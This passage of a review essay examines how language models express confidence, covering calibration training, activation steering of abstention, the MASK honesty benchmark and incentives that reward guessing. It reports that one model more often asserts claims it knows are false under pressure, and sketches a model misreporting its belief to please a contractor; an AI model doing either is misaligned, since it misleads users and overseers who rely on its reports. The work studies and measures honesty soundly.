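Li and colleagues also measured P(True) for comparison, but only in the original Llama model. It ranked answers almost as well as the trained model's stated confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.669 against 0.674. The original model's stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.592. The original model therefore already had useful information that its stated percentages didn't convey.

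A related experiment left Llama unchanged and trained a single added layer to predict confidence from Llama's final activations. This reached an AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.131, most of the improvement achieved by the fully trained model. Together, these results are good evidence that the activations can help predict whether an answer is right. They suggest that much of the error in stated confidence arises when the model puts its confidence into words.

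But a model can also give good confidence estimates for another model's answers. Li and colleagues trained the small Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own (an average ECE of 0.097 against 0.164) and ranked the answers slightly better. The Llama model had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it must have used the question and the answer.

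The training questions also affected what the model learned. When Llama was trained on school arithmetic instead of general knowledge, its ECE on trivia fell from 0.190 to 0.100, but its AUROC stayed at 0.60. It had learned to match its confidence to its accuracy more closely on average, without getting better at telling which trivia answers were right.

### CalibSFT and its transfer figures

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* presents a second training method, CalibSFT. Its starting point is that models rarely write low numbers. Before training, fewer than 5% of the three tested models' confidence figures were below 50%. Reinforcement learning then has little to work with, because it can only reward numbers that the model sometimes writes. If a model writes the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal for the raw score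 behind that number is

$$\pi_i(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing it and $J$ is the average over all numbers. With the same advantage in reward, a number that the model writes once in 1,000 replies gets a signal 100 times weaker than one it writes once in ten.

CalibSFT therefore teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. Each training answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question in 60% of attempts, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. Across all attempts, these targets average 60%, matching the success rate, while right answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones.

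The next table shows the transfer results for Qwen3-8B. Each cell compares ordinary reinforcement learning for confidence with the same procedure after CalibSFT. The model was trained on mathematics, so the last two columns test it on other kinds of questions.

| Reading | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated probability | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
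| "Token probability" | 0.150 → 0.101 | 0.836 → 0.877 | 0.305 → 0.193 | 0.697 → 0.715 |
| "Self-consistency" | 0.176 → 0.097 | 0.854 → 0.876 | 0.305 → 0.182 | 0.708 → 0.725 |

All three rows measure stated confidence, so the improvements don't show transfer across three formats. The "token probability" comes from the digits of the confidence figure, not from the words of the answer, and the "self-consistency" measure averages the confidence the model stated with its majority answer. Neither is independent of the format the researchers trained, which would explain why the rows are so similar.

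The results for CalibSFT without reinforcement learning also show that a lower ECE can be misleading. On tasks other than mathematics, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. On a set of school arithmetic problems, where the model was right about 95% of the time, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. Much of the change evidently came from the model giving lower confidence scores in general, which helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones.

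*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflected the agreement among its own samples. The preregistered method failed, but a version devised afterwards did better. A stronger test of whether different formats draw on a shared internal state would train only stated confidence, then measure the token probabilities of the answers, P(True) and the coverage of written intervals.

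### Whether models act on their confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models decline to answer. They gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. They recorded the token probability of the chosen option, adjusted with a temperature fitted on other questions. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain".

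The models then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. A 10-point rise in its earlier token-based confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information.

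Confidence was the researchers' best predictor of whether GPT-4o would abstain, but it left most of the model's choices unexplained. Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered from 63.7% to only 69.1%. Its token-based confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had abstained on the same number of questions but always on those with the lowest confidence, its accuracy on the rest would have been above 90%, assuming normally distributed confidence for right and wrong answers. This comparison is rough because the new prompt changed some answers, but GPT-4o clearly made poor use of the information in its output distribution.

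In all four models, stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it also predicted abstention independently of token probability. Both measures are therefore useful for predicting whether a model will decline to answer. The setup also somewhat favoured token probability, because the models abstained by picking a numbered option from nearly the same list.

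To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They ranked questions by a margin,

$$m = \max_i C_i - C_{\text{abstain}},$$

where $C_i$ is the adjusted token probability of option $i$. They took the average activations for 25 questions with a high margin, subtracted the average for 25 with a low one, and added the difference to the activations on new questions, or subtracted it. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

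This shows that the altered activations control abstention. It is weaker evidence that they represent confidence in being right, because the margin includes the probability of abstaining, so altering them to raise the margin almost has to make abstention less common. Accuracy on answered questions also fell only slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7%, while the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%.

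In a final test, the prompt told the models to seek advice from a better-informed model whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. The models used their confidence to follow this rule, but with the wording that worked for the other three, Gemma sought advice on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that led Gemma to seek advice most often at a threshold of 100%. A model's actions therefore depend on the prompt's wording, as its percentages do.

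A model's actions can also conflict with its numeric ratings. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it replied in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it used a numeric scale on which 5 meant "certain". Someone who read only the ratings would have expected the model to abstain far less often than it did.

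Training can make a model's stated confidence slightly more useful for deciding which answers to revise. Li and colleagues used a prompt that told models to revise any answer with a confidence below 50%. The accuracy of their trained version of Qwen rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on general-knowledge questions and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, while the original model's accuracy fell slightly on both.

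CalibSFT brought larger gains when researchers applied the rule themselves, accepting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above a cut-off that kept errors below 10%. On mathematics, they could accept 63% of answers with CalibSFT, compared with 31% without it. Stated confidence can help people decide which answers to accept even if the model doesn't use it in its own decisions.

### One state with several readings

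Evidence from inside the models gives some support to the view that uncertainty is not a single quantity. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes work by Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that one direction in the activations tracks a model's stated confidence and another tracks calibration. The two directions are at right angles, so moving the activations along one does not move them along the other.

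Right angles don't make the readings unrelated, though. If $h$ is the list of activations and $a$ and $b$ are the two directions, the readings are $a \cdot h$ and $b \cdot h$. Across many questions, their covariance is

$$a^{\top}\Sigma\, b,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together. This can be large even when $a \cdot b = 0$. If two activations always rise and fall together, a direction that reads only the first is at right angles to one that reads only the second, yet the readings agree perfectly. To show that stated confidence misses what the model has computed, researchers also need the correlation between the readings, or evidence that one predicts errors and the other doesn't.

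Kumaran and colleagues could decode more about confidence from the activations just before the answer than either token probability or stated confidence showed alone. Both measures seem to draw on a shared internal state with several components, and each captures only part of it. This fits the result for the untrained Llama model, in which P(True) carried information that the stated percentages lacked. It also explains how both measures can help predict abstention even though each is imperfect.

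On this view, the best format depends on what the researcher wants to predict. The best evidence of what a model will do is its behaviour under the same prompt, and repeated sampling is the most direct way to find out what it would answer next time. A trained readout of the activations, or P(True), can predict errors better than the percentage stated by a model that hasn't been trained to report its confidence.

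Almost none of this work tests written intervals. Piskorz and colleagues decoded the spread of numeric answers but never asked the model for a range, and the abstention experiments used multiple-choice questions. Hu and Simmons found that people's willingness to bet followed their stated confidence but hardly followed the width of their intervals. A similar test could let a model choose between winning a prize if the truth falls inside its own 90% interval and having a 70% chance of winning the same prize. A model that acts on the requested 90% should choose its interval. If it consistently chose the 70% chance, its own choices would imply that the interval was too narrow.

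## What the choice of format means for tests of honesty

A model is honest if it says what it believes, and calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. It can be either without the other, so a model that gives a 90% interval and then bets as if the chance that the interval contains the answer were below 70% could look dishonest without being so.

The model in the river example is 90% confident that a river is between 836 and 1,164 km long, and reports that confidence. It is honest, although its intervals contain the truth only 59% of the time. Another model might be 95% confident in half its answers and 55% confident in the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. If it reports 75% confidence every time, its reports are perfectly calibrated, because 75% of its answers are right. But it never reports its actual confidence, and users can't tell which answers are doubtful.

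### Comparing a statement with a belief

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants someone to accept as true. Accuracy depends on whether the belief is true, so a model that repeats a misconception it holds is inaccurate but not lying. The researchers argue that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy, which makes models look more honest as they learn more facts.

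To apply this definition, a researcher has to measure the model's belief, and the result depends on the format. Suppose a tourist board wants a river to sound long, and the model from the river example writes that the river is "more than 1,050 km long". The model's belief is still centred on 1,000 km with a standard deviation of 100 km. The table compares the claim with that belief, measured in five ways.

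| Measure of belief | Result | Does the claim contradict it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess | 1,000 km | Yes |
| Probability of more than 1,050 km | 31% | Yes, if believing something means giving it more than 50% |
| "Is it longer than 1,050 km?", asked three times, with the likeliest answer each time | No, no, no | Yes |
| The same question, with answers drawn in proportion to the belief | Mixed answers 64% of the time | Usually unclear |
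| 90% interval | 836 to 1,164 km | No |

The belief and the claim are the same in every row, but the model appears to lie in only some of them. In the third row, the model answers "no" three times although its confidence is only 69%, so consistent answers don't imply strong belief.

Claims about confidence have the same problem. When Kim and Kang changed the text before the same answers, the answers' average token probability rose from 15% to 73%. A stated confidence of 75% would seem greatly exaggerated compared with the first figure and barely exaggerated compared with the second. Anyone who accuses a model of lying about its confidence therefore has to say whether "belief" means the spread of its answers, what its activations contain or how it acts.

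### Asking about beliefs without pressure

MASK contains 1,500 examples. Most pair a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement, with neutral questions about the same fact. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two questions about related details. Another language model then identifies the answer in each reply. If the neutral answers conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count a lie.

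This rule keeps them from treating confusion as deceit. They also exclude prompts that claim to present new evidence, because these could change what the model believes as well as what it says.

The researchers checked their method in two ways. Human labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched their verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. The first check shows that the automatic judge usually read the replies correctly, but not that the neutral replies revealed a belief. The second relies on another statement from the model whose honesty is in question.

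MASK can show that a model given a reason to mislead contradicts the answer it otherwise gives consistently. But the answers it collects are a yes, a no or a number, never a probability, so it can't detect exaggerated confidence. A model that is 60% sure of a fact and calls it certain would pass. The test also excludes deception by omission by design.

How unclear answers are counted also affects the scores. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasions and missing beliefs count toward it. In the original 2025 results, a Llama model with one billion parameters had the lowest rate of lying, at 13%, but it was explicitly honest in only 14% of examples. Repeating the prompts raises the measured rate of lying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of examples when the researchers ran each prompt once, and at least once in 42% of examples when they ran each prompt ten times.

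### Stated confidence in factual tests

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single answer each. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers measured calibration in two formats. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, every model overstated it. When they instead asked each question 100 times and measured confidence as the share of the most common answer, the confidence of OpenAI's o1-preview roughly matched its accuracy.

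On the same test, the same model looked overconfident in one format and nearly calibrated in the other. Part of the difference may come from the researchers grouping replies by matching the text, since two wordings of one answer could then count separately, which would lower the measured confidence.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, also use stated percentages. Their test has 2,500 expert-written questions, and the model gives each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. They score it with root mean square (RMS) calibration error:

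$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

RMS calibration error uses the same quantities as ECE but gives large gaps more weight. If half a model's answers are perfectly calibrated and the other half are overconfident by 40 percentage points, its ECE is 0.20 and its RMS error is 0.28, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

In the original results, every model had an RMS error above 70%, probably partly because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If the organisers remove those 800, the model will be wrong on all the remaining questions while still reporting 80% confidence. Newer models were not used to select the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes.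 *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that calibration describes a model's confidence on a particular set of questions, not the model alone.

Tests of stated confidence can show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on the chosen questions, but not whether the model is sincere. A model that misjudges its knowledge can get the same score as one that deliberately overstates its confidence.

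*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) concludes that confidence percentages add little information beyond the models' words. With SimpleQA's confidence prompt, models from several families reported high confidence in wrong answers and almost none when they said they didn't know. But high confidence in wrong answers doesn't settle this, because the models could have been even more confident in their right answers. A measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, would show whether they were.

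### What recent system cards measure

System cards are reports in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, has a section on honesty and hallucinations. Its headings are factual hallucinations, MASK, self-recognition bias and copying of answers. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview included MASK, factual hallucinations and questions with false premises. Calibration does not appear in any of these headings.

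The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows are false when it judges those claims fairly harmless. This result is about honesty because it compares the model's statements with its beliefs.

The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. These results don't show whether the model has become more confident in its answers or more willing to answer when unsure. Researchers could find out by asking both models for a probability on every question, including those they declined.

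A model that knows more facts isn't always more cautious about answering. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis, but 15th on a measure of how well models avoid wrong answers when they could admit ignorance. A model that often answers wrongly may be reckless or mistaken, and it is lying only if it doesn't believe its answers.

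### How grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary grading encourages models to guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should answer however unsure it is. A model that says "I don't know" when unsure will score lower than an equally capable one that always guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", including *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose main score is accuracy.

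They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. With a threshold of 75%, it costs three. (The paper says two, which is the correct penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.)

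Allowing a model to abstain doesn't remove the incentive if the score is badly designed. SimpleQA's combined score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers out of all questions, and right answers out of those attempted. If a model attempts $a$ of $n$ questions and gets $c$ right, its score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{n+a}.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, attempting it adds $2p$ on average to the numerator of the F-score $F$ and 1 to the denominator, so answering raises the expected score whenever $p$ exceeds $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being correct. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this score can reward guessing and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative.

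The argument shows what a model should do to get the best score, but not how much of models' actual guessing comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues don't test this by retraining a model under different rules. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. If only the answer counts, a guess labeled "20% sure" scores the same as one labeled "99% sure". Human raters' preference for confident replies is a more plausible cause of the inflated percentages.

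Researchers can also measure confidence by varying a stated threshold and checking whether the model answers only when its chance of being right is high enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It avoids adding up the probabilities of many wordings, but it also tests whether the model can follow the rule. A failure could therefore reflect trouble with the instruction, like Gemma's in the advice-seeking test, rather than a false belief.

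### Reporting calibration beside accuracy

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result. This would be easy for most existing tests, because it requires only a confidence value and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. They also want reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in a paper. A benchmark could adopt their proposal and also penalize wrong answers, since the penalty would change the main score and the calibration score would be reported alongside it.

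One argument for reporting confidence is that two models with 90% accuracy are not equally useful if only one of them flags its mistakes. This is a good argument, but it supports measuring discrimination at least as much as calibration, because a model can be calibrated without flagging any of its mistakes.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in practice than calibration, while Kim and Kang recommend reporting both. Which measure matters more depends on the use. A hospital that sends a model's least certain answers to a doctor needs a good ranking, which AUROC measures, even if the percentages are all too high, but a patient who reads "90%" as a nine-in-ten chance needs the percentage to be right.

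### What users conclude from an answer

Most users see neither token probabilities nor a percentage, so they have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their experiments, 301 people read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities of the answer letters or by P(True).

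The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, and their estimates were also less well calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions, these participants usually overestimated the models' accuracy.

In further experiments, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. People responded sensibly to the phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

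The researchers then selected the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's own confidence. In these cases, participants gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at identifying mistakes, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, so the gaps may differ for current models. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so their multiple-choice sample had a higher proportion of low-confidence questions than the full dataset. This probably made participants look more overconfident.

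One could object that only stated confidence matters, because users never see other measures of a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense agree that users and other programs rely on what a model writes. This is a strong argument when judging how well a model informs its users. It even counts against many calibration tests, which ask for a percentage that ordinary replies don't include.

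Someone who looks only at a model's statements can't tell a lie from a mistake, because they have nothing to compare the statements with. Internal measurements, such as token probabilities, can also help correct what users see. Steyvers and colleagues needed the models' token probabilities to work out which expression of uncertainty suited each answer. A developer who recorded only the wording would know that users were misled, but not whether the model had information that could have warned them.

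### Is a narrow interval dishonest?

If a model's 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, its claims of 90% confidence mislead people. But those claims may still match the model's own confidence, as in the river example. The model may also be unable to turn a requested probability into an interval width, as GPT-4o-mini's nearly constant coverage suggests, in which case it is failing to use the format more than it is misreporting its confidence.

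A method from *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) can help detect this failure. It collects intervals at several confidence levels, groups the questions by the size of the true answer and compares each group's coverage with the requested level. The final score averages the errors over all levels, but the results at each level are more useful here. If coverage stays flat as the level rises, the model probably can't use the level. If coverage rises but stays too low, the model is using the level at least in part, and an honest but overprecise belief could explain the remaining shortfall.

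To show that a model was dishonest, a test would have to show that its answer conflicted with its own belief and that it had a reason to mislead. Suppose a model is asked neutrally for a 90% interval for the cost of a building and answers 8 to 14 million dollars. A contractor who wants the estimate to look reliable then makes the same request and gets 10 to 11 million. If the model, asked separately, still gives the narrower range only a 40% chance of containing the cost, it has probably misreported its belief to please the contractor. MASK pairs neutral requests with pressured ones, but its numeric questions require single values, so it can't detect this kind of lie.

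### Reporting the format

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for studies that compare token probabilities with stated ones. The checklist also applies to honesty tests, because any of the choices it covers can change the apparent gap between a model's statements and its beliefs.

| Choice | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| How the model produced the answer | The prompt and the sampling settings |
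| Which answer the researchers scored | That the token probability and the right-or-wrong mark both refer to the model's own answer |
| Scoring context | The full text before the answer, including the chat format, and where the answer begins |
| Token probabilities | How the researchers combined them |
| Correctness | The grading rule and the form of the answer |
| Calibration | The formula and the bins |
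| Discrimination | AUROC or another measure of ranking |
| Statistical uncertainty | Confidence intervals for the difference between the two signals |
| Supplied answers | Their source and exact wording |

No scoring context is neutral, so Kim and Kang recommend choosing the one that matches the intended use. If a model checks its own answer before giving it, researchers should read the token probability after the prompt that produced the answer. If it checks answers from another source, they should calibrate it on answers from that source, because a cut-off that suits the model's own answers may not suit others.

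Benchmarks can already apply part of this advice. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science, has models report their confidence while writing each proof, before a verifier accepts or rejects it. The results list each model's calibration error alongside its acceptance rate from the same run.

An honesty test should use several formats on the same questions. For each answer, researchers could collect a stated probability, P(True) and the agreement among repeated samples, each in a new conversation so that earlier replies don't influence later ones. For numerical questions, they could add intervals at two or more levels and the probability that the value exceeds various thresholds. They should collect all of these with and without a prompt that pressures the model to mislead. If only the stated probability changes under pressure, the model is probably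 misreporting its confidence. If every measure changes, the prompt may have changed the model's belief.

The results should list calibration and discrimination separately. The model that is 95% sure of half its answers and 55% sure of the rest has an accuracy of 75% and an ECE of zero, whether it reports those figures honestly or says "75%" every time. But its AUROC is 0.77 if it reports them honestly and 0.50 if it always says "75%".
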